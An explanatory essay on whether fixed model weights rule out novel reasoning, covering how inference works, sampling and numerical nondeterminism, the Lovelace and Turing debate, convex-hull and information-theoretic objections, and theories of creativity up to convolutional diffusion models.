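# Whether training determines everything a model does when prompted, and what that means for claims of novel reasoning

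## What is fixed when a model answers a prompt, and what is not?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating that computation many times. The result depends on a very large collection of numbers called the model's weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so they are the same for every user and question.

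A model can follow instructions that nobody had written when its training ended. But some critics argue that if the weights never change, training must have settled in advance everything the model can do, so nothing it produces is new reasoning. Judging that argument requires knowing which parts of the process training fixes.

### How training sets the weights

K2-Horizon, a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a convenient example because its developers released the training data and code along with the models. According to their report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest model has about 379 billion weights.

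Those numbers start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives stretches of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material were synthetic, meaning that the developers' software generated them rather than people writing them.

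A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a quiz question, which such a model may follow with a second quiz question because quiz questions on web pages tend to come in lists. Later training stages change this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning for search, office work, tool use and scientific reasoning, among other things.

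All of these stages adjust the same weights. After the last stage, the weights are "frozen" and the model is ready for use (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026, *Controllable AI*). A developer can train it further and release the result, but that gives a new set of weights.

### From prompt to answer

Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. It begins with a prompt, which here means all the text the model receives, including the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and web search results.

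*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes what happens next. The model scores every token in its fixed vocabulary (250,624 tokens in the larger K2-Horizon models) as a candidate for the next position. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. Most language models use this loop, though some refine an entire passage at once.

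From the second token on, the loop makes the model's own output part of its input. A model can therefore write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer and then use them. Early versions required worked examples in the prompt, in the pattern that *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as question, intermediate reasoning steps, answer. Current reasoning models produce a chain of thought without such examples.

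One line covers the whole process:

y = f(weights, prompt, random draws)

Here y is the output text and f is the procedure just described, including the loop. Engineers design f. They choose the network's layout before training starts. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that the decoding rule is a fixed procedure that the model does not learn. Of the three inputs, training sets only the weights. The prompt comes from outside after training. Some decoding rules use random draws to pick tokens, and a random-number generator produces these as the model runs.

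Training also does not fix the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes afresh for each prompt. Hydari and Iqbal give a simple example. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of learned numbers, which never changes during inference. The model scores a token by comparing that list with a second list, which represents the text so far and changes with every prompt. The same token can therefore score high after one prompt and low after another, even though the weights are the same.

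Training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the sequences that fit into 15 trillion tokens of training text. The weights must therefore contain some way of computing replies, good or bad, because they cannot store one for each prompt.

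### Two definitions, one set of weights

Suppose a user makes up the verb "morv". One prompt reads, "To morv a number is to double it and add one. What do you get if you morv 7?" Another reads, "To morv a number is to subtract it from 100. What do you get if you morv 7?" A capable model correctly answers 15 to the first and 93 to the second, using the same weights both times. The answers depend on both the knowledge of English and arithmetic in the weights and the definition of "morv" in the prompt.

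Researchers have run tests of this kind since the early large models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 produced a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is odd but shows that it used the definition.

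Those few examples don't rule out that the model was relying on the general shape of such sentences. *WinoDict* (2022), a test that replaces ordinary words with invented ones defined in the prompt, included a control for this. When the researchers left out the definitions, even their best model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, scored no better than chance, so the information was coming from the prompt. Even with the definitions, models scored at least 18 points lower than on the same problems with familiar words.

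A prompt can even override something the weights encode strongly. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told an open model with 14 billion weights to treat one ordinary word as if it were another, then gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". If the prompt had declared that "letter" should mean "mouse", the model tended to complete the sentence with "letter". Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the substitute rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the normal word fell from 18% to 2%. But adding one more sentence that used the words the opposite way reversed the preference.

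In-context learning is when a model does a task better because of examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights. The term caught on before anyone had established whether the model learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns from its training, a question Brown and colleagues deliberately left open in a footnote. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), leans towards the second reading and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining.

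### What the random draws do

The third input is the easiest to misunderstand. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first "morv" prompt has only three possible answer tokens: "15", which is correct, "14", which results from not adding one, and "8", which results from not doubling. Let the model's scores for them be 2, 1 and 0. The standard formula, softmax, turns a score z into a probability proportional to exp(z/T). T is called the temperature, and whoever runs the model sets it.

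| Temperature | "15" (score 2) | "14" (score 1) | "8" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. To sample, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose part of that range contains it. At temperature 1, the first 66.5% of the range belongs to "15", the next 24.5% to "14" and the remainder to "8", so a draw of 0.70 yields "14". At temperature 0.5, the same draw yields "15". The random number generator is an ordinary algorithm, and restarting it from the same state gives the same draws. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

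Nothing in this procedure checks the arithmetic. "15" is the most likely draw only because the model scored it highest, and the scores came from the weights and the prompt. Had the model scored "14" highest, a lower temperature would have made the mistake more frequent. Hydari and Iqbal warn against the common idea that sampling means the network explores different lines of reasoning and settles on the best. Some systems do generate many attempts and choose among them, but choosing is a separate step that needs a test, a vote or a second model. Ten samples at temperature 1 would almost certainly include a "15", but without that step nobody could tell which answer to believe.

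### Why temperature zero is not quite repeatable

On real services, the same weights and prompt often produce different texts even at temperature zero, where no token is drawn at random and the output should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

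The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round as they add, so the order of additions can change the total. In the company's example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its sums, so the final digits of the scores depend on how busy the service is. This usually makes no difference to which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied, and everything after that token may then differ as well.

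Thinking Machines Lab confirmed the diagnosis by replacing the routines responsible with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The replacements were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even after some tuning. Developers of serving software have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the problem as an obstacle to reproducible testing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, a rounding difference in the early tokens can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

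The weights and the visible prompt do not always determine a deployed model's output, even with sampling switched off. Whether the model writes "Queens" or "New York City" can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. This variation would be a poor reason to credit the model with new reasoning, because rounding and random draws add variety without by themselves favoring correct answers. If a fixed model can reason its way to something new, the explanation has to lie in what f does with the weights and the prompt.

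### Inside and outside the training data

Three terms from statistics help describe how far a prompt can take a model beyond its training. The training distribution is the kinds of examples a model saw in training and their relative frequencies. Its support is the set of tasks or inputs that have nonzero probability under that distribution. A task or input is out of distribution if it is unlike those the training distribution produces.

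These ideas are clearest in small laboratory models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard set-up in which researchers train a network on lists of number pairs, each generated by one of a fixed collection of linear rules. In terms of rules, the support is that collection. A new list generated by one of these rules tests the model inside the support, even though the numbers are new, while a list generated by a new rule tests the model outside it.

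Nobody can draw the line so neatly for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and "out of distribution" means little unless one specifies in what respect. The "morv" prompt is out of distribution in its vocabulary, assuming no training document contained the verb, but its arithmetic is ordinary, since doubling a number and adding one must appear in many textbooks. A critic can fairly reply that the model only applied a new word to a skill it already had.

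The harder cases are prompts that call for a method, or a combination of methods, absent from the training data. When a model with fixed weights answers one of these correctly, had training already determined the answer, or had it only given the model the means to work it out? If the model worked it out, can that count as reasoning in a new way?

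## What does the determinism objection claim, and does its conclusion follow?

The determinism objection holds that fixed weights rule out new reasoning. One form of it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In Note G, she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only help people with what they already knew how to order it to do.

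Lovelace expected the engine to give people answers they didn't have. One of her examples was the Moon's motion, where astronomers' hand calculations agreed exactly on only about a third of some 295 coefficients. She also pointed out that nobody needed to have worked a formula through beforehand, as long as somebody knew the series of operations, but she denied that the engine could find the method.

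### Surprise and originality

The best-known reply is in Turing (1950), a paper on whether machines can think, which considers several versions of the objection. Alan Turing answered the claim that a machine never does anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work was more than "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He thought it better to ask whether a machine can surprise us, and reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly what they would do.

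Turing didn't expect that reply to silence anyone, and it shouldn't. His better point was that it is a fallacy to assume that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. If people did know all that, there would be no point in working out consequences. People can write down a complete set of rules and still not know what the rules will produce. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another. He defied anyone to study its replies and then predict its answer to an untried number.

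Later in the paper he proposed programming something like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine does only what people know how to order. The description also fits the developers of current models, who choose the data and the training algorithm but do not write the weights. Turing (1951) went further in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He accepted that the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined", but if a program led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

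Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise. Surprise and originality can occur separately, since a rainbow can surprise people without originating anything and a friend can prove an original theorem that surprises no one. Delacroix applies this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose "move 37" had a value that no expert had seen. AlphaGo picked one of the many moves that the rules allow. In Delacroix's view, the Go experts did the originating, because they recognised that the move undermined their shared assumptions about strategy. Originating something, on this view, requires questioning the conventions of a practice while remaining intelligible to the people who hold them.

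Delacroix is right about surprise, which depends on what the observer knows. But the standard for originating is much more demanding. Staying within the rules can't be what disqualifies AlphaGo, since every step of a valid proof also stays within the rules. For language models, it is enough to ask the narrower question of whether a model can work out a correct answer by a method that its training did not supply. It could do that without surprising anyone or changing any human practice.

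### From the programmer to the training data

In the modern version, training data takes the place of the programmer's orders. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". In an interview for Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender said more simply that the data is the source of the patterns and the system reproduces them in use. Both sources predate the current reasoning models, so they are best read as the origin of the argument.

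Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make the case against more recent models, up to GPT-5.1. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thickened oil and then settle on the battery, which looks like a mechanic weighing explanations. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model is reproducing the form and content of the many such explanations in its training text. They argue that chains of thought likewise imitate the way people set out their reasoning, and that in the training data such steps tend to accompany correct solutions. They add that when a model beats people on a test, it may have seen many similar examples.

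They concede that models can be creative and can recombine known pieces in novel ways. But they think a model, unlike a mechanic who can test the battery, has no way to test the explanations it proposes against the world unless engineers connect it to other systems.

The theory is weakest in explaining why models succeed. Floridi and colleagues say a model "may" have seen similar examples, but this is a guess about the training data. If every success counts as a sign of similar examples, no success could count against the theory. However, they also predict that if someone slightly changes a familiar puzzle, people will adapt and the model may fail. A model that kept succeeding on well-chosen changes would be evidence against the theory.

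Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) give the most formal version of the objection in *The Novelty Horizon, $H_N$*. They hold that a model's novelty is "limited to interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus". Interpolation means filling in between known points, and the convex hull is, roughly, the region those points enclose.

### Three meanings of "determined"

Here is the objection in steps:

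1. Training sets a model's weights, and the weights stay the same in use.
2. The weights, the prompt and the random draws together fix the output.
3. So training determines everything the model does.
4. Nothing that training determines is new reasoning.
5. So a model cannot reason in a new way.

Steps 1 and 2 are true, leaving aside the rounding effects on busy servers. Step 3 omits the prompt, but a critic can fix this by saying that training determines what the model would do for every possible prompt and every possible series of random draws. Step 3 is then true too. The problem is in step 4, because "determines" can mean at least three things.

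In the causal sense, the claim that training determines everything a model does means that the output can't vary once the prompt and the random draws are given. In the content sense, it means that the training data already contained the answer or a pattern from which the model copies it. In the range sense, it means that the model is competent only within its training distribution.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument changes the meaning of "determines" partway through. Steps 1 and 2 establish only that training determines the output in the causal sense, but step 4 is plausible only in the content or range sense. The model merely retrieved the answer if it was in the data, and it can't solve a new kind of problem if its competence ends with the training distribution.

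A pocket calculator shows why the change matters. Its circuits are fixed at the factory, and the same keys always give the same result. Ask for 48,317 × 90,286 and it displays 4,362,348,662, if the display is long enough. Nobody stored that product. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and the calculator needs no list of them because it has a procedure for multiplying. Compare it with a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12:

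| Sense of "determined" | Printed table | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: the same question always gets the same answer | Yes | Yes |
| Content: the answer was there beforehand | Yes | No, only the procedure was |
| Range: competence ends with the stored examples | Yes | No, it ends with the size of the display |

Both are completely determined in the causal sense, so that fact can't tell anyone which of the two they are holding.

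Engineers put the multiplication procedure into the calculator, and nobody should credit it with novel reasoning. The example shows only that the objection's conclusion does not follow from its premise. A language model is a less clear case, because no engineer wrote its procedures. Gradient descent may have produced stored answers, like the printed table, for one subject and a working procedure, like the calculator's, for another. Researchers have to find out which by experiment, because the weights are frozen in both cases.

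It also matters what a description leaves out. Floridi and colleagues imagine a man named Jones who wears a suit on exactly those days when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to someone who can't see the coin, but they are perfectly predictable to someone who can. Saying "training determined the answer" makes the opposite mistake. It treats the prompt as part of the model, as if the coin were part of Jones. The prompt arrives after training, and without it there is no particular answer to determine.

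In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes just before an effect and regularly brings it about, while a structuring cause is the reason the trigger has that effect. For example, moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, and the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they make the cursor respond to the mouse. In these terms, the prompt triggers a model's answer, and training is a structuring cause of it.

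The programmer of the mouse software did not decide that the cursor would be in the top left corner at noon, but no movement of the mouse will take the cursor off the screen. A critic can say that training limits a model in the same way. That is a claim about the range of outputs training allows, and its truth depends on how wide that range is. Unlike a mouse movement, a prompt can also do some of the structuring itself. In the "morv" prompts, the definition determined which answer the model gave to the same question about 7, which is close to redefining what moving the mouse left does.

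### Does new work have to stay inside the convex hull?

Kimuya and colleagues offer an apparent proof of the range claim. They define a "Novelty Horizon" and place a task beyond it if any of three conditions holds: the task needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data, it needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not capture, or it concerns information from after the last training date. They then define a task as beyond the horizon if and only if the model cannot do it reliably. This makes failure outside the hull true by definition, so someone still has to show that real models fail there.

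Their evidence is an experiment with an electrical circuit containing diodes. They compared real measurements with numbers produced by scripts a language model had written. Real readings of voltage and current each carry their own noise, so they never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical discrepancy was 5.78 × 10^-3 ohms in the real data and 5.31 × 10^-17 ohms in the generated data, which is about the scale of a computer's rounding error. When the researchers gave the model the full experimental procedure, all the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the region where the diodes matter.

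The model did badly, since a competent physicist writing such a simulation would have added independent noise and got the voltage range right. How the failure relates to the hull is much less clear. Kimuya and colleagues place the circuit outside it because standard texts underrepresent the physics involved, but those texts may still cover that physics, and its rarity doesn't establish whether the circuit lies inside or outside the hull. The condition about dates is also too strong as stated, because a prompt can supply information from after training, as the experiments with invented words showed.

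The geometry also has problems. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For the numbers 2, 5 and 9, it is every number from 2 to 9. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. To apply this to pictures or text, one has to turn each example into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

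In a space with many dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training examples. Suppose there are 99 training examples and one new example, all drawn from the same distribution, and each consists of 100 independent measurements. On any one measurement, the chance that the new example is neither the highest nor the lowest of the hundred is 98%. The chance that this holds for all 100 measurements is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of falling inside the hull is lower still, because an example can be within the training range on every measurement and still lie outside the hull if its combination of values is extreme.

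Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) made this into a general argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. As a rough guide, that is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions, 11 trillion for 100 and 6 × 10^27 for 200.

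They also checked real images, using a network that represents each picture as 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, at least 90% of the test images in three standard collections lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Image classifiers still do well on new pictures, so being outside the hull can't be what makes a model fail. A 2020 paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, had likewise concluded that when data vary in many independent ways, even handling new examples from the same distribution means leaving the hull.

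Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that whether test images lie inside the hull depends on the space used. A village on a curved coast road can lie between two towns along the road but off the straight line that joins them on a map. Bonnasse-Gahot argued that a network's internal numbers are like the map, and used a second network to compress 128 of them into a handful that act like distance along the road. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that smaller space.

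Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compressing data can make points appear to lie inside a hull when they don't. No corner of a many-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but eight popular methods of reducing data to two dimensions make some corners appear to. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this by showing that the compressed version kept what the network needed for its task. But the same image still lies inside the hull in one space and outside it in another. A claim about the hull of a whole training corpus means little until someone specifies the space, and Kimuya and colleagues do not specify it.

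Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples was a better guide than the hull to whether a network would classify an image correctly, and that the connection was stronger in better networks. This gives critics a more defensible claim, that models do worse as problems become less like those they trained on. It is still a claim about range, and the support for it here comes from small networks that label an image in one pass, which are quite different from a language model that writes thousands of tokens of intermediate work and reads them back.

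### The same argument applied to people

Turing listed what goes into an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. People don't choose their initial state, and they choose only some of their education and experience. If nothing produced by a thing's history can count as new reasoning, step 4 also rules out new reasoning in every theorem humans have proved. Delacroix, who takes Lovelace's side about machines, accepts that circumstances and history shape people's beliefs, norms and desires. On that view, people are original when they work from within what they have inherited and change something.

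So the critic needs some other difference between people and models. This is no evidence that models reason, of course. Pebbles have histories too.

Floridi and colleagues argue that people correct their hypotheses through experiment, scrutiny and debate, while a model lacks these safeguards unless engineers add them. They regard the need for these additions as proof of their point. That inference seems hasty, because people also do much of their checking with instruments, paper and colleagues, and we still consider their reasoning their own.

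Critics also reply that people go on learning. Working on a problem makes lasting changes to a person's brain, whereas a model starts its next conversation with the same weights as before. A mathematician who finds a trick in March can use it in June without a reminder, but a model with frozen weights needs either the trick in its prompt or more training. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens after a piece of reasoning, and a person who solves a puzzle has still solved it even if they forget the solution by morning.

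The critic might mean learning during the problem. In 1950, Turing asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that the permanent rules don't change. Learning changes lesser rules that have "only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which legislators pass and repeal ordinary laws. Similarly, a language model's weights stay fixed while its activations and the text it reads change from one token to the next. The definition of "morv" works like an ordinary law for as long as it remains in the prompt.

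## Can a fixed computation produce anything new?

The most rigorous form of the determinism objection rests on a theorem that computing cannot add information. This objection would apply to any program that turns an input into an output, so it needs no facts about language models. The theorem is correct, so the dispute is about what it implies.

### The bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have a very low K, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because it has no pattern to exploit and the program must spell it out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the bound:

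K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here f is any deterministic procedure, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for it, and c is a constant. The bound holds because you can combine the shortest program for x and the shortest program for f by adding a short instruction to run the second on the output of the first. The combined program prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer.

A language model computes its output from its weights, the prompt and random draws. The weights were computed from the training data, and the random draws usually add little information beyond the seed of the generator that produced them. In this sense, the output can contain no information beyond what was in the model's training, its prompt and its random seeds.

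The bound rules out very little, even though it sounds like the objection's conclusion. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights, which come to about 6 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Even if 99.9% of that is redundant, 6 billion bits remain, while a book-length proof of a million characters takes about 8 million. The bound then permits every possible text of that length, including correct proofs of open problems.

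Nobody could use the bound to prove that a particular text was too complex for a model to have produced, either. Finzi and colleagues cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, on the complexity it can prove a text to have. The system can't prove that any particular text exceeds this limit, even though nearly all long texts do.

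By this measure, a mathematical proof adds almost nothing to the statement it proves. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post by kothasuhas, describes a short program that goes through all finite strings and tests each with the proof checker Lean. Given unlimited time, it would find every theorem Lean can verify. With one more line, it would stop at the first proof of a chosen statement. The complexity of that proof therefore exceeds the complexity of the statement by at most a constant, even if the proof is a thousand pages long. This applies even to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

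### The work the bound leaves out

The two prime factors of 8051 are fixed before anyone looks for them. Someone who divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes will find them on the twenty-third try, when 83 goes in exactly 97 times, but someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it at once as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A factoring program is short, so by the measure of Kolmogorov complexity, the pair 83 and 97 contains little information beyond 8051 itself. That measure leaves out both the twenty-three divisions and the shortcut that avoids them.

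With larger numbers, the difficulty of factoring lies entirely in the computation. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in a useful amount of time, although checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication.

The same difficulty arises in logic. In a valid deduction, the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true, so it rules out no possibility that the premises left open. By that measure, valid deductions are never informative, even though people seem to learn from mathematical proofs. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction".

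D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, argue that the idea that a conclusion is "contained" in its premises conflicts with what is known about computation. In first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", no algorithm can decide for every argument whether the conclusion follows. In the simpler Boolean logic of "and", "or" and "not", a truth table always settles the matter, but each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows. An argument with 300 basic statements needs about 2 × 10^90 rows, and no known shortcut is fast in every case. Premises can therefore determine a conclusion that nobody who accepts them is able to work out.

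In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the computational work needed to produce a string, called logical depth. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) define a string's depth as the least time in which a nearly incompressible program can compute it. A program is nearly incompressible if it can't be shortened by more than a set number of bits. Without that condition, every string would be shallow, because a long program could contain the string and print it.

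A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program is little more than a copy of them. A table of the best move in every chess position with six pieces appears to be deep. A short program can generate it from the rules of chess and a search procedure, but that program has to run for a long time, and nobody knows an equally short one that is fast. A course transcript from Complexity Explorer describes deep objects as containing "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

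Depth captures what the complexity bound misses, but it doesn't show who or what did the computing. A deep proof must have taken a lot of computation, but a mathematician whose paper was in the training data may have done it, and the model could then recite the proof quickly. To credit the model, researchers would also have to show that neither the answer nor most of the work behind it was already in the weights.

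### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures of information seem paradoxical because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, 8051 and "83 × 97" carry the same information. They instead propose measuring information for an observer who must finish within a time limit T.

Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the possible data X within that limit. For each program P, add its length |P| to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities:

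|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

P* is the program with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data, which represents the structure the observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which represents what still looks random to that observer.

A secure random-number generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. By the classical measure, the output contains no more information than the seed and the short program that expands it. But for any observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic time limit, the output contains nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues prove this result in general, assuming that secure generators exist. A deterministic procedure can therefore create information for such an observer, although the information in this case is almost all randomness, which is not what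 people want from a reasoner.

Researchers used cellular automata to test whether a fixed computation can produce structure for a model to learn. A cellular automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon learned all they could. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as the researchers used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, was high. The three programs are all deterministic and differ only in their eight-bit rule, but only rule 54 produced a lot of structure for the models to learn.

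Another of their experiments bears more directly on the claim that a model can only reproduce what is in its data. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols from an eight-symbol alphabet, using a random table of how likely each symbol was to follow any other. The model received an incomplete copy of the table, followed by the sequence. The program only had to look up probabilities in the table, but to predict well, the model also had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols it had seen so far. Its final error matched that of an ideal predictor that did both, so the model had learned a method of estimation that the program behind its training data never used.

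Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example they take from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that can predict the name before the detective reveals it has to infer the murderer from the clues. So a model trained to imitate people can learn methods those people didn't use, contrary to a common view, although this experiment shows it only for one simple kind of estimation.

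Epiplexity only partly answers the objection. It is a property of a data source relative to a learner, so it can't show whether a particular answer was new. Researchers estimate it by training neural networks, so the estimates depend on how good the training is. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any given new task. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that the measure is static, since it describes how much structure is available in principle but not how a learner extracts it.

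The classical bound still holds, and a critic could also reply that all this merely changes the definition of information. But the bound concerns an observer who can run any program for any length of time, and nobody who asks a model a question can do that. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about physics. Researchers already have the equations, but running a simulation turns structure implicit in those equations into a form researchers can use.

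### New to whom?

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is personally new if whoever produces it has not had it before, and historically new if nobody has had it before. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof has done something personally new but not historically new, because others first proved it some 2,500 years ago.

For a language model, personal novelty most naturally means that neither the training data nor the prompt contained the idea. Historical novelty then implies personal novelty, because neither can contain what nobody has produced. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model might work out a result that was already published in an old journal outside its training data. Its reasoning would be no worse for that. Historical novelty is easier to establish in one respect, since researchers can search the literature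 even when a company keeps its training data secret. But historical novelty alone is worth very little, since twenty tokens drawn at random almost certainly form a sequence that nobody has written.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, also divides creativity by how the idea comes about:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking, such as a new theorem in an established branch of geometry.
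- Transformational creativity changes the style itself, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's parallel postulate.

Boden held that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, describes the third kind as thinking something that one couldn't have thought before, given the "conceptual spaces" in one's mind. This looks like the hard case for a fixed program, because it's unclear how a program with fixed weights could do what it couldn't do before.

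The answer depends on whether "couldn't" refers to the program's code or to the rules it is currently working with. A program can never do anything that its code prevents for every input. But it can store working rules as data, generate ideas from them, and then change the rules to generate ideas the old ones excluded. Turing made this distinction between permanent and temporary rules. A fixed program can therefore transform a style of thinking in Boden's sense. Whether a given language model does so is a separate question, and it is much easier to demonstrate that a model combines familiar ideas.

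### Images assembled from training patches

Researchers can trace the combination almost pixel by pixel in diffusion models that generate images. During training, the model receives images with random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

If a diffusion model learned to remove noise perfectly from a finite set of training images, it could produce only those images. As the noise diminished, the picture would move closer to one training image, making that image the best guess at what lay under the noise, so the next step would move the picture closer still. Real diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images but usually make new ones, so their originality must come from useful errors in how they perform the task.

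Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the failure to two restrictions in convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The first is locality, which means that at each step the network adjusts a pixel using only a patch of the image around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere. Shifting the input therefore shifts the output by the same amount, and the network has no information about the position of a pixel far from the border.

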